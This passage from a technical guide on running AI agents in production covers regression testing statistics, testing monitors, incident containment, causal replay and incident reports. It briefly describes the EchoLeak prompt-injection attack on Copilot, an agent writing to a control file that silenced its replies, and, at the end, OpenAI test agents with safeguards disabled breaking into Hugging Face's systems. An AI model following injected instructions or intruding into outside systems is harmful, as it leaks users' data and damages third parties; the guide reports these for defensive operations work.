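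| User reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone misses the output |

### Fixed tasks and declared settings

Fixed test tasks are requests that the operator repeats on a schedule and whose correct results are known. They have to run on the live configuration, with the same prompt, model, tools and program version that users have. For the calendar agent, one task could be to move a meeting in a test account and notify three test attendees. Software then checks the calendar and the three mailboxes. Some tasks should start from difficult conditions that occur in real use, such as a session left idle overnight, a nearly full context or a series of meetings that somebody has already edited.

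A program can compare declared with actual settings without using a model. The operator keeps a list of what should be running and with which settings, and the program checks it against the configuration snapshot and the live system. This would find the housing association's booking tool pointing to a test database. It could also settle disputes about whether a repair has taken effect. For example, InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) reports one user's claim that brevity instructions remained in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, which anyone with access to the live prompt could check.

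The comparison should only report differences. Wu's program also corrected them automatically, and it caused three incidents before the operators stopped it from making changes during audits.

### How many runs a small drop needs

Fixed tasks can miss a small loss of quality simply because there are too few runs. Anthropic gives neither the starting score nor the number of runs behind its 3% drop, so suppose that an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. The number of independent runs needed for each version is

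n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23] / (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,940

The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real drop of this size 80% of the time. With 200 runs per version, it would detect the drop only about 11% of the time. A result of "no significant change" from a small test is therefore almost no evidence that quality has stayed the same.

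Running both versions of a model on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a difference, because comparing results task by task removes the variation in how hard the tasks are. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each should succeed on about half of these tasks.

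For a three-point drop, the number of tasks depends on the share that flip, here called r:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r − 0.03²) / 0.03²

If 10% of tasks flip, the operator needs about 860 tasks. Of the 86 flips, about 56 would be losses and 30 would be gains, a split that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. If 20% flip, the operator needs about 1,740 tasks. Pairing barely reduces the number of tasks needed when results are mostly random, which is likely for agents that take many steps.

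Scores can flip without the model getting worse. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% of scores flipped when they repeated a test, and up to 2.8% when they changed the hardware or serving software in ways that should make no difference. Tiny rounding errors can change a model's output even when its random variation is switched off. But the paired test detected a real drop of 0.79 percentage points over 25,282 tasks after a change that stored some of the model's working data less precisely. Treating the two scores as independent would have left that drop in doubt.

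An operator can save more runs by removing tasks whose scores never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and 5,604 questions got the same score every time. The remaining questions contained 86% to 89% of the flips in two later comparisons. The calendar agent's operator should still keep any task whose failure would be serious, such as keeping a medical appointment out of an email, even if the agent has always passed it.

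Repeated testing raises the number of false alarms. If an operator compares a new batch of runs every day at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Dividing the 5% by 30 brings the monthly chance back below 5%, but each comparison then needs about 5,950 independent runs per version. The operator could use fewer runs by repeating the test with new runs whenever it raises an alarm, and acting only if the second test also raises one. Only one false alarm in 20 would survive the repeat, but a drop that a single test detects 80% of the time would trigger both alarms only 64% of the time.

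Stopping as soon as a running total looks significant has a similar effect, so the operator should fix the number of runs or the dates of the checks in advance. Running several tests at once also causes more false alarms. Kübler and colleagues combine results from different sets of tasks in three ways and raise a flag if any of the three combined results is significant, which could increase the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%.

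### Gradual release with a control group

In a gradual release, a small random group of users gets the new version while a control group keeps the old one. Both groups use the system during the same weeks, so a holiday or a new kind of request affects both. An operator who only compared this week with last week could mistake the effect for a fault.

Suppose the calendar agent handles 10,000 runs a day and 5% of them, or 500, go to the new version. Because the control group is 19 times as large, the new version needs about 1,620 runs to reveal a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, which takes a little over three days. In practice it takes longer, since runs by the same user tend to succeed or fail together. The comparison also requires a way to tell whether each run succeeded, such as checking whether the user undid the change within a day.

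A small release can miss a rare danger, just as a test before release can. An average can also hide a large loss in a small group. If a caching fault lowers success from 80% to 65% only in resumed sessions, and these make up a fifth of all sessions, overall success falls to 77%. Detecting that drop in the average takes about 2,940 sessions per version. An operator who counts resumed sessions separately needs, per version, only about 135 of them, or about 680 sessions in total. The operator should choose a few groups in advance, such as resumed sessions, long conversations and each model, because testing dozens would raise the chance of a false alarm, as repeated looking does.

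The release also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. A fault that requires an hour of inactivity can't appear in the first hour, and one that builds up in memory may take weeks.

### What drift measures can show

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour. Drift measures compare recent runs with an earlier reference period, using quantities that are easy to record, such as reply length, similarity to earlier replies, or the share of runs that use each tool. Since nobody has to judge whether a run succeeded, the measures can cover all traffic.

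However, they can show that something changed but not whether it got worse. The brevity line would have shortened Claude's replies, as intended, and that measurement would not have revealed their lower quality.

Quality can also fall while the usual measures stay steady or even improve. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined models whose accuracy fell as conversations grew longer. Most of the loss came within the first 20 turns, before a drift detector would have a reference period. In 100-turn conversations, a consistency score rose between turns 6 and 15, and fell from 0.79 to 0.64 only long after most of the accuracy had been lost. The failing model's replies had become more alike and still made sense locally. None of the study's early-warning tests worked.

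Bajaj cites a study of agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. No standard metric in that study detected more than two of seven kinds of failure.

Measuring what an agent does may be more useful than measuring its prose. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's independent analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. An operator could track this as the number of files read before each edit. The calendar agent's operator could track how often the agent reads the calendar before moving a meeting. Laurenzo's analysis was retrospective, and Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of it. It shows that such a measure can be informative, but not that it would have given an early warning.

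### Reports from users and readers

Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the Claude Code problems. The most useful reports came through the program's `/feedback` command or included a reproducible example. A complaint that the agent "feels worse" is hard to investigate on its own.

A feedback button can attach the run number and configuration snapshot to each report, with the user's consent, and open a field for what the user expected. Staff can then count reports per 1,000 runs for each version, setting and type of session. According to *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*, a blog post by the software vendor Apidog, OpenAI improved its feedback command during the Codex investigation to link reports to particular groups of servers and types of hardware. For Claude Code, a count by session type might have separated the complaints about forgetfulness from those about shallow answers.

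Reports also depend on whether users believe someone reads them. According to InfoQ, some Claude Code users felt that Anthropic's first response implied nothing was wrong. And nobody complains about an automated job whose output goes straight into another program.

Staff therefore need to read outputs as well. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week, with no programming allowed, to check the quality and timing of replies, how much useful information they contained and whether there were too many alerts. Such reading is more informative when the outputs are chosen at random. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one faulty output. If only 0.5% are faulty, the chance is 22%. Reading works best for failures that are common and for those that are obvious.

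Attempts to automate the reader's work have only partly succeeded so far. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that scans the same assistant's output with five fixed rules and sends suspicious texts to a language model. The model must quote its evidence word for word, and software discards any quotation that does not appear in the text. In tests, the rules caught all six known fabrications and flagged none of the four sound texts, but they missed all four fabrications of a new kind. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left no trace in the output that a reader could have found. The program can take over the search for known failures, which leaves the person more time to look for unfamiliar ones.

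### Testing the monitors

A monitor that reports no problems may have stopped working. In Wu's assistant, 67 governance checks passed every day for months because they were running empty commands. The program that ran the checks looked for their code under the wrong field name, found nothing, and reported success without executing anything. The operators discovered this only when they broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed.

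Deliberately causing a fault is the most direct way to test a monitor. The operator first confirms that the monitor reports no problem, then causes the fault, checks that the right person receives the alert, repairs the fault and confirms that the alert clears. A test that ends when the alert appears in a log would miss an alert that nobody receives. For the calendar agent, an operator could use test accounts for the five hazards in the register:

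| Hazard | Deliberate fault | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| An email contains private details | Send a test email that repeats the title of a private test event | The system holds the email |
| A fixed meeting moves | Move a fixed test meeting without approval | The author of the prompt receives an alert |
| The calendar and the email disagree | Change the calendar just after the agent has sent the email | The second reading reports a mismatch |
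| The agent can use extra calendars | Give its account access to one test calendar | The next daily comparison reports it |
| Users approve without reading | Put a clearly wrong email in an approval request, with delivery switched off | The user refuses it |

The last test gives the operator a direct signal that approval times can't provide, but it tests people, so the operator should tell users that such tests happen.

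A fault used to test an alert has to resemble a real one. Wu describes an alert that was meant to detect a complete loss of the language models by searching the logs for a certain phrase. The program it monitored had never written that phrase, but a unit test still passed because whoever wrote the test had put the phrase into the test data. A better test would have been to switch off the model connection in a test copy of the program and see what it wrote to the logs.

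Wu also found a scan for leaked passwords that gave the same reassuring message whether it had found nothing or could not run, and an audit log integrity check that still passed after somebody deleted the whole log. The automated reader had ten silent failures of its own by the end of the study period. In one of them, its reports wrongly stated that its verdicts affected the quality scores, but the software added the verdicts only after the scoring instructions were complete.

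A new monitor can also raise too many alarms. Wu first ran the automated reader without letting it affect scores or alerts, and wrote down the conditions for switching it on before looking at the results. On its first day, before the 26-day trial began, the reader wrongly flagged repeated star ratings from about ten sources. After Wu corrected the rule, it flagged nothing during the trial or in the 12 recorded days after it was switched on. Because there were no flags, Wu reports the reader's precision as undefined rather than 100%.

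Passing a deliberate fault test shows only that a monitor works for that fault. It could still miss a variant, as the automated reader did four times. A judge or classifier also needs more than one successful test, because its results vary. If it catches 20 test faults out of 20, it could still miss up to about 15% of similar ones. The operator should repeat the tests after every change to the monitor or the system, since a renamed field is enough to disable a check.

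### Measuring the monitoring

The number of alerts is a poor measure of how well monitoring works, because it can rise when either the system or the monitor gets worse. Three other measures are more informative.

**Detection delay** is the time between the start of a failure and the moment someone who can act on it learns of it. Anthropic's published dates give only upper limits of 15 days for the caching fault and 4 days for the brevity line, since detection must have come before the repair. The lower effort setting lasted 34 days, but users complained soon after it began, so much of that time went into deciding what to do. An operator should record the dates of the start, the first report, the confirmation and the repair separately. Otherwise it may add monitors when the problem is slow decisions.

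The average time to detect a failure looks too short while old failures remain undiscovered, and it can rise when monitoring improves. In September 2026, Wu found that two jobs had saved 327 empty notes over about five months. The discovery added a long delay to the record, but it left the system better monitored.

A monitor, a member of staff reading outputs, a user or an outsider may notice a failure. If users find most serious failures, the monitors are failing to detect something that users can see. The operator should count silent failures separately from crashes, because automatic alerts catch crashes easily and including them would inflate the overall detection rate.

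**The share of hazards with a tested signal** counts a hazard only if a recent deliberate fault produced the expected result. If the calendar agent's operator ran the five tests above and three succeeded, the share would be 60%, even though every hazard has an entry in the signal column. Operators could raise the share by deleting difficult hazards from the register or adding trivial ones, so they should also list the serious hazards that still have no tested signal.

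## Containing an incident and restoring service

Once someone discovers a failure, the operator has to contain it, which means limiting further harm, and then restore the system to a working state. Both usually have to happen before anyone knows the cause.

### The order of work

Suppose a user tells the calendar agent's operator that the agent mentioned her medical appointment in an email to eight colleagues. The developer on duty first confirms the report by opening the trace and reading the email. If that will take more than a few minutes, the developer can pause outgoing emails before checking, since a temporary pause causes little disruption.

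The developer then saves the trace and configuration snapshot and suspends automatic log deletion. This has to happen before any repair, because repairs change what an investigator will need to examine. Restarting a program can erase what it held in memory, and clearing the agent's stored notes can destroy the text that misled it.

Next, the developer disables `send_email` to limit further harm. The developer must also stop any queued emails and any other agent to which this one has handed work.

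To restore service, the developer rolls the system back to the last configuration that worked. Parts that depend on each other must be restored together, since Monday's prompt may not match a tool that changed on Tuesday. A rollback affects only what the system does next, so the eight colleagues still have the email, and any meeting the agent wrongly moved is still at the wrong time. The developer can use the traces to find everyone affected, and somebody then has to correct each calendar and tell the user what her colleagues received.

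Finally, the operator watches for the failure to return. If the failure had occurred in one run in 200 and the fix had no effect, the chance of seeing no failure in the next 600 runs would be (1 − 1/200)^600, or about 5%. At 10,000 runs a day, 600 runs take less than an hour and a half. For a failure that occurred in one run in 10,000, the same confidence requires 30,000 runs, or three days. The count includes only runs in which the failure could occur. After the repair of Claude Code's caching fault, for example, new sessions would not have shown whether the repair had worked, because the fault affected only sessions that users resumed.

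### The narrowest action at each level

A narrow containment action leaves more of the service running, but it works only if it blocks every route to the harm. The table lists the main options.

| Level | Action | Side effects | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Block one kind of output | Some harmless replies disappear too | Yes |
| Model | Change to another model or an earlier version | Behaviour changes in every task, and prompts written for the old model may work less well | Yes, as long as the supplier still offers the old model |
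| Instructions and context | Remove a document from retrieval | Answers that relied on it get worse, and copies may remain in memory | Yes |
| Instructions and context | Clear the agent's memory | Useful notes disappear, such as a tenant's earlier complaint | Only from a saved copy |
| Instructions and context | Roll back the system prompt | Improvements made in the same version disappear | Yes |
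| Tools and integrations | Disable one tool, or only its ability to write | Tasks stop halfway, and the agent may look for another route | Yes, but somebody has to do the missed work |
| Settings and infrastructure | Roll back one setting | The problem that the setting solved may return | Yes |
| Settings and infrastructure | Revoke a credential (a password or key that gives the agent access) | Every other program that uses it stops working | No, the operator has to issue a new one |
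| People and organisation | Give a named person the queue or the approvals | Work slows down, and that person gets tired | Yes |
| Any | Stop the service | Everyone loses it, including people who need help urgently | Yes, but requests made in the meantime may be lost |

Operators rarely know the level of the fault when an alert arrives, so it is safer to act where the harm leaves the system. If the housing association finds a gas report filed as routine, the fault could be in the model, the prompt, the priority scale, the database address or the unread queue. Sending every message that mentions gas or a strange smell straight to a person on duty contains the harm in each case. The association can then look for the fault without leaving tenants at risk.

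Stopping the whole service is the right choice when no narrower action would contain the harm, or when nobody can tell how far it has spread. Operators took this step in 12% of the *RealHarm* cases.

### What engineers did in Microsoft's incidents

The most detailed evidence on restoring service comes from Microsoft's own records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in the company's generative-AI services with those in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. The general comparison uses hundreds of thousands of incidents. Two people sorted a much smaller set by symptom, cause and remedy, using severe incidents that already had a detailed analysis of the cause. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.9 on each of the three in the best of several rounds of sorting.

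Of the severe incidents, 49.8% involved slow or failing services, 35.7% failed deployments, and 14.5% invalid outputs. Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of them, configuration errors 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1%, and mistakes by operating staff 12.7%.

| What ended the incident | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised fix | 22.4% | Block a user who bypassed a limit |
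| Recovery without intervention | 19.7% | A retry succeeds |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Return to an earlier version of the software that runs the model |
| Change of configuration | 13.0% | Disable a failing feature |
| Repair of infrastructure | 12.1% | Add machines or restart a component |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% | Rewrite a prompt |
| Change of code | 7.6% | Remove invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions |

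Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. Writing, testing and releasing a correction takes time, so engineers often restored service another way and could correct the bug later. The order of work described above follows the same reasoning.

Engineers took an average of 1.12 units of time to mitigate a generative-AI incident and 0.65 units for an incident in other services. Microsoft doesn't disclose the length of a unit. By these averages, generative-AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long, though the paper elsewhere gives 1.83. The other services used more improvised fixes (54.7%), which are quick. This could explain at most part of the difference, because generative-AI incidents took longer within every type of remedy.

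Late or unclear detection probably contributed to longer mitigation times. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of other incidents, and incidents that people reported took longer to mitigate. Incidents with a written troubleshooting guide ended sooner. Writing such guides would be reasonable, but the comparison doesn't prove that they save time, because engineers tend to have guides for problems they already understand.

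*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. The researchers also work at Microsoft, so their study is not an independent check on the other one.

| Class | Incidents | Common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 (60%) | Requests that take too long; too little memory or computing capacity |
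| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Wrong deployment templates; faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or wrong headers (the technical details sent with a request) |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Faults during a release; badly set alerts |

Monitors detected 115 of the 156 incidents before customers reported them. Engineers only watched in 75 cases. They made an urgent change to code or configuration in 44, added capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14, rerouted traffic in 7, and deleted a deployment in one. Rerouting and restarting were the faster remedies. Ranganathan and colleagues want software to make more of these decisions. A quarter of the April incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of the May incidents took more than about 49 hours.

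Both studies examine live systems, but they mainly cover service failures. All 156 incidents in the inference study have an error code, so it could not include a failure in which every request succeeded but the answer was harmful. Only about five of the 156 involve invalid outputs. Chen and colleagues do include poor answers (10.7%) and faulty content filters (3.8%), but they have no category for an agent that does the wrong thing without an error. The email about the medical appointment would have counted as a successful request. The remedies in these studies are therefore good guidance for restoring service but weak guidance for stopping an agent whose harmful actions produce no errors.

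### Responses to public incidents

News reports include more harmful behaviour. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 articles about AI incidents from the OECD's monitor, the AIID and AIAAIC. A language model found a response to the incident in 6,893 of them and labelled each response. The researchers started from an MIT taxonomy of mitigations, which its creators had compiled from published frameworks, and added four categories for responses that did not fit:

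- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a feature;
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as a court order;
- economic, financial and market controls, such as compensation;
- avoidance and denial, in which an organisation rejects responsibility.

These four and two further subcategories together received 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40%. Frameworks written in advance evidently leave out much of what organisations do after a failure. Among the corrective actions, the most useful distinction for containment is between restricting the system and restricting its use. An operator can remove the calendar agent's email tool for everyone, or leave the tool in place and suspend the agent only in the clinic where an attendee list is private. Air Canada took the broadest option, suspending its chatbot completely after a dispute over a refund.

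The taxonomy doesn't measure which responses worked, and some, such as denial, change nothing for the person harmed. For one case, about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the model found responses including an apology and a statement that thousands of people would be checking content. The counts are also of articles rather than incidents, so a widely reported incident can weigh more than an obscure one.

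### What two hours of delay can cost

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed data for two hours. The harm from such an exposure depends on how fast it accumulates and how long it lasts:

harm = rate × (detection time + containment time)

Containment time runs from when someone able to act learns of the failure until the action takes effect, including any wait for approval. Suppose unauthorized people opened ten records a minute, and detection took 90 of the 120 minutes. Only the two-hour total comes from the Meta case.

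| Change | Duration | Records opened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 1,200 |
| Containment takes half as long | 105 minutes | 1,050 |
| Detection takes half as long | 75 minutes | 750 |
| A limit of two records a minute, with the original delays | 120 minutes | 240 |

The limit helps most in this example because it works before anyone has noticed a problem. It would also slow legitimate work, so an operator would set it a little above the normal rate. At ten records a minute, an incident that lasted 32 hours, as a quarter of Microsoft's severe incidents did in April 2025, would expose 19,200 records. An incident length that is tolerable for a slow service can be far too long for an agent that acts every few seconds.

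The formula assumes a steady rate, which many incidents don't have. If somebody copies the entire dataset in the first minute, ending the exposure an hour earlier saves nothing. If other systems act on the agent's wrong output, the rate rises and an early stop saves more than the formula predicts.

### Letting the agent repair the damage

Software can shorten both delays by detecting and repairing the damage during the run. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system of written rules that an agent applies after its own tool calls. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, a condition in ordinary language and a remedy. For example, after running a program, the agent checks whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, looks for others and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

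The tests used three kinds of agent, all based on GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that performs household tasks in a simulation, and one that operates a web browser. According to Xiao and colleagues, detection, repair and prevention of a repeat each succeeded in more than 90% of cases. In the household tasks, the agent repaired 92% of incidents when it was given written remedies and 81% when it had to work out its own.

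On average, a check took between 7 and 12 seconds and a repair between 11 and 26 seconds, far faster than any human could respond. The checks made harmless tasks take about 1.4 times as long in the household and browser tests. They raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks. With 50 tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the browser agent failed to complete 27 of its 35 tasks for other reasons. A false alarm would end a legitimate task and could also leave behind a rule that blocks similar ones.

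All of these tests used benchmark tasks, not a live system. As with AgentSpec, the results are limited because people wrote the main set of rules for the risks they then tested. The new rules reduced the code agent's incidents from 54 to 6 and then to none over three rounds, but each round repeated the same 100 tasks.

The agent that caused the damage also assesses and repairs it, so one misunderstanding can affect the original action, the assessment and the repair. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence. Automatic repair can also destroy evidence. One of their example rules makes the agent delete a phishing email, although an investigator would want to read it. An operator who uses such rules should have separate software save a copy of the evidence before any remedy runs.

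### Tying estimated risk to changes in the system

AIR responds to particular events, whereas *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes software that would continuously estimate a system's risk and change the system's configuration when the estimate gets too high. It divides risk among three sources (datasets, hardware and models) and gives each a budget, or maximum acceptable risk.

At every step the software predicts what the system will receive and do next, then measures how unexpected the actual event was:

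surprise = −log(probability that the software gave to the event)

An event's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its predicted probability, so it is about 0.1 for an event with a predicted probability of 90% and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. Surprise alone does not trigger an intervention, because it does not measure whether an event is harmful. The software uses the whole history of events and interventions to estimate the risk from each source. If an estimate exceeds that source's risk budget, the software can restrict a dataset, reduce the available computing power or switch to a safer model.

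The software can learn to identify the component responsible from past cases that record the configuration at the time, such as the model version, document sources and available tools. A new case is added to the training data only after further evidence supports the suspected cause, for example if changing that component changed the behaviour. Otherwise, the software would learn from its own guesses.

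Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees under stated assumptions. One concerns whether an intervention reduces total risk on average. If it works with probability p and then reduces risk by at least B, and risk otherwise grows by at most A, total risk will not rise on average as long as

p ≥ A / (A + B)

If a successful intervention removes 0.2 units of risk and an unsuccessful one lets risk grow by up to 0.3, the intervention has to work at least 60% of the time to keep risk from rising on average. The proof can't establish how often an intervention works, so an operator would have to measure that in its own system through repeated trials of each intervention.

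The evidence for CENTRY is proofs and an illustrative example, not a trial on a live system. CENTRY also attributes failures to only three sources, which leave out much of a deployment. If the housing association's booking tool pointed to a test database, the software might attribute the failures to the model and replace it even though it worked. Banerjee and Raju allow for further sources, such as outside tools and human oversight, but each one makes it harder to tell from behaviour alone which is at fault. For now, an operator can adopt the simpler part of the idea by recording every configuration change with the failure rates before and after it.

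### When software should stop the system

Software can stop an agent within seconds, while a person may need half an hour to see the alert and decide. The person may also know that the alert is a mistake. Stopping automatically does less harm on average if

p × r × t × h > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of alerts that are correct (the precision), r is the number of harmful actions per minute, t is the number of minutes a human decision would add, h is the harm from each action, and c is the harm from a wrong stop.

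Suppose one alert in five is correct, the calendar agent sends two harmful emails a minute when it malfunctions, and a person would take 30 minutes to decide whether to stop it. Stopping the agent immediately prevents an average of 0.2 × 2 × 30 = 12 harmful emails per alert. Because 80% of alerts are wrong, stopping immediately is the better choice unless a wrong stop does more harm than 12 / 0.8 = 15 such emails. Delaying routine notices for half an hour would rarely do that much harm, so software can make this decision.

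The housing association's assistant received 400 reports of gas or strange smells in six months, or about 2.2 a day. If reports are equally likely at any time, a two-hour stop has about a one in six chance of affecting at least one. An automatic stop is acceptable only if it sends tenants to the emergency line instead of an error page, and the association should test that route in advance.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. If software halts the calendar agent after it has told three of eight attendees about a new meeting time, the other five will turn up at the wrong time. The agent's tools should record which steps are complete so somebody can notify the rest or reverse the change. An automatic stop should block new tasks first and interrupt a task in progress only if continuing is more dangerous than leaving it half done.

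Most operators can sensibly let software take narrow, easily reversed actions, such as holding emails or making a tool read-only, and have a person decide on anything broader. The temporary hold should stay in place until that person answers, so that a missed alert doesn't release the emails. The person on duty also needs the authority to stop the service without further approval.

People reported more than a third of the generative-AI incidents at Microsoft, so they should be able to stop a system even when no monitor has raised an alarm. They may also need to check an alert before acting on it. In Microsoft's generative-AI services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in its other services.

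Neither software nor a person can contain harm that is complete when the action ends. In the AIR tests of the code agent, Xiao and colleagues considered repair impossible in 18 of 25 risk categories, covering 445 of the 567 incidents. Those categories include posting sensitive files online and deleting files. When a language model wrote the remedies, it sometimes proposed restoring a deleted file when no copy existed. Damage to outside organisations is even harder to repair because the operator doesn't control their systems, as in the agent incidents of July 2026 (see the next section).

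An operator can make some of these actions reversible by delaying their effect. If the calendar agent's emails wait in an outbox for two minutes, a check that takes 12 seconds has time to finish before anything leaves the company. Deleted events can go to a recycle bin for 30 days, and payments can wait until the end of the day. The delay has to be longer than the usual detection time, and the agent must not have permission to skip it or empty the bin. If an action can't be delayed, the operator has to require prior approval or prevent the agent from taking it.

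## Finding the cause and reporting the incident

Once the service is running again, the operator can use the saved trace and configuration snapshot to work out why it failed. The cause determines what to repair and, in some cases, what the operator must report to an authority.

### What started it, what spread it and what hid it

Before repairing anything, the operators of the assistant that Wu describes had to identify the event that set off the failure (the trigger), the design flaw that spread it (the amplifier), and whatever kept people from noticing it (the concealer).

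In one incident, the assistant sent its user no replies for 13 hours, even though every component worked as designed. After finishing a task, the model had saved a note in a file with an ordinary-looking name, HEARTBEAT.md. If this file has any content, the software that runs the agent instructs the model to answer with a fixed code word when nothing needs attention. The model then answered every message with the code word, which the program that delivers replies removes before sending.

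| Role | What happened | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model chose a reserved file name for its note | Model |
| Amplifier | The model's ordinary file tool had permission to write to a control file | Settings and infrastructure |
| Concealer | The delivery program emptied the replies and raised no alarm | Tools and integrations |

Wu's operators blocked the model's file tools from writing to any file with a special function, so the model's choice of file name no longer matters. An investigator who stopped at "the model wrote to the wrong file" would be right, but would probably tell the model to avoid that name.

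Whenever a failure recurred in Wu's records, the first repair had addressed only the trigger. For example, the operators added a missing line of code to one script, and two days later an automated tool omitted the same line from eight others. New triggers will keep appearing, but operators can change the amplifiers and concealers in their own designs.

Wu's procedure also includes finding out why the failure didn't happen earlier. Several harmless conditions may have existed for months before they first coincided, and comparing snapshots can show which one was new.

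An operator can blame the model for almost any agent failure, because the model writes the tool call that does the damage. That explanation is useful only if another model would have acted differently with the same context, tools and settings, which the operator can test.

### Replaying a run with one component changed

Replaying a failed run with a single change can separate a cause from something that merely happened at the same time. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step of a failed run this way. Software keeps the run as it was up to step t, replaces the action at that step with the correct one, and lets the agents continue from there. If τ is the failed run and R(τ, t) is the replay, then

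K(τ) = {t : R(τ, t) succeeds}

and the decisive step is the earliest one in K(τ). In the calendar agent's disclosure, that is the step where it wrote the email. The answer is correct but doesn't help much, because the system prompt and permissions apply throughout the run and so are not steps. To test them, the operator has to repeat the run with a different configuration.

When outputs vary, one repeat is not enough to show that a change had an effect. Suppose the agent discloses the appointment in 12% of runs with the same input. If an engineer changes something irrelevant and reruns it, the agent will still behave correctly 88% of the time. Even ten correct runs in a row would occur 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰) without any repair. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore repeats a step many times with the same model and settings, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

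The same idea works for whole configurations. Suppose somebody recently told the calendar agent to explain every change politely. The operator replays the original request 200 times in each of four configurations, using test copies of the calendar and mail server. The results here are invented.

| Configuration | Runs that disclose the appointment (of 200) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As it was on the day | 24 | 12% |
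| A different model | 20 | 10% |
| The original model, without the new prompt line | 6 | 3% |
| The original model and prompt, with private titles removed before the model writes the email | 0 | 0% |

The difference between the models could easily be chance, but chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one the prompt line makes in fewer than one comparison in a thousand. Without the line, the agent still discloses the appointment in 3% of runs. The line made disclosures common, but they were possible only because the titles were in the context. Removing the titles is therefore the better repair, although 200 runs without a disclosure are still consistent with a true rate of about 1.5%.

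Changing one component at a time can miss causes that interact. If either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, repairing only one changes nothing. *Causal Agent Replay* handles such interactions with Shapley values, which average each change's effect over all possible orders of making the changes. The method found the right causes in synthetic cases where the researchers already knew them. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tested single-step changes on four sets of tasks, including code generation and medical browsing, and used failed runs to produce small, verified repairs. These results support the approach, but investigators of live incidents rarely have a known answer to check against.

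Replay also has practical limits. Recorded tool results are useful only while the agent makes the same calls as it did in the incident. Once its calls differ, a test copy of the tool has to respond. The supplier may have withdrawn the model version involved.

### What an incident report should contain

People outside the operator's organisation need enough information to test their own explanations of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors include training, the system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent notices, how it interprets information, what it decides or how it carries out an action. In the paper, "cognitive" describes only behaviour and doesn't imply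 that an agent thinks like a person.

They recommend putting some information in the report and keeping more sensitive details for investigators who ask:

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant parts of the logs, with sensitive details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including any written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
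| System | Exact model and system version; links to public documentation; settings such as temperature (how much outputs vary) and random seeds | Internal documentation; a log of changes for each version; secure access to the same version for reconstruction |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions, instructions and access requirements; the services it reaches; the user data it collects | What the agent tried to do and what came back; how it got access; the tool's state before, during and after; errors |

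Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for the last column with EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Nobody can tell from the public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations require different fixes. Logs and reasoning traces could help investigators decide between them, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

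Wu would add how long the failure went undetected and who noticed it. A report also needs a place for staff decisions, which don't fit well into any of the three groups. If someone sees an alert and decides to let the system continue, the reason won't be in the agent's logs.

Such reports depend on how long the evidence is kept. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it kept none.

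### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The agents were running in an internal test environment, not in a customer product. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software weaknesses, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

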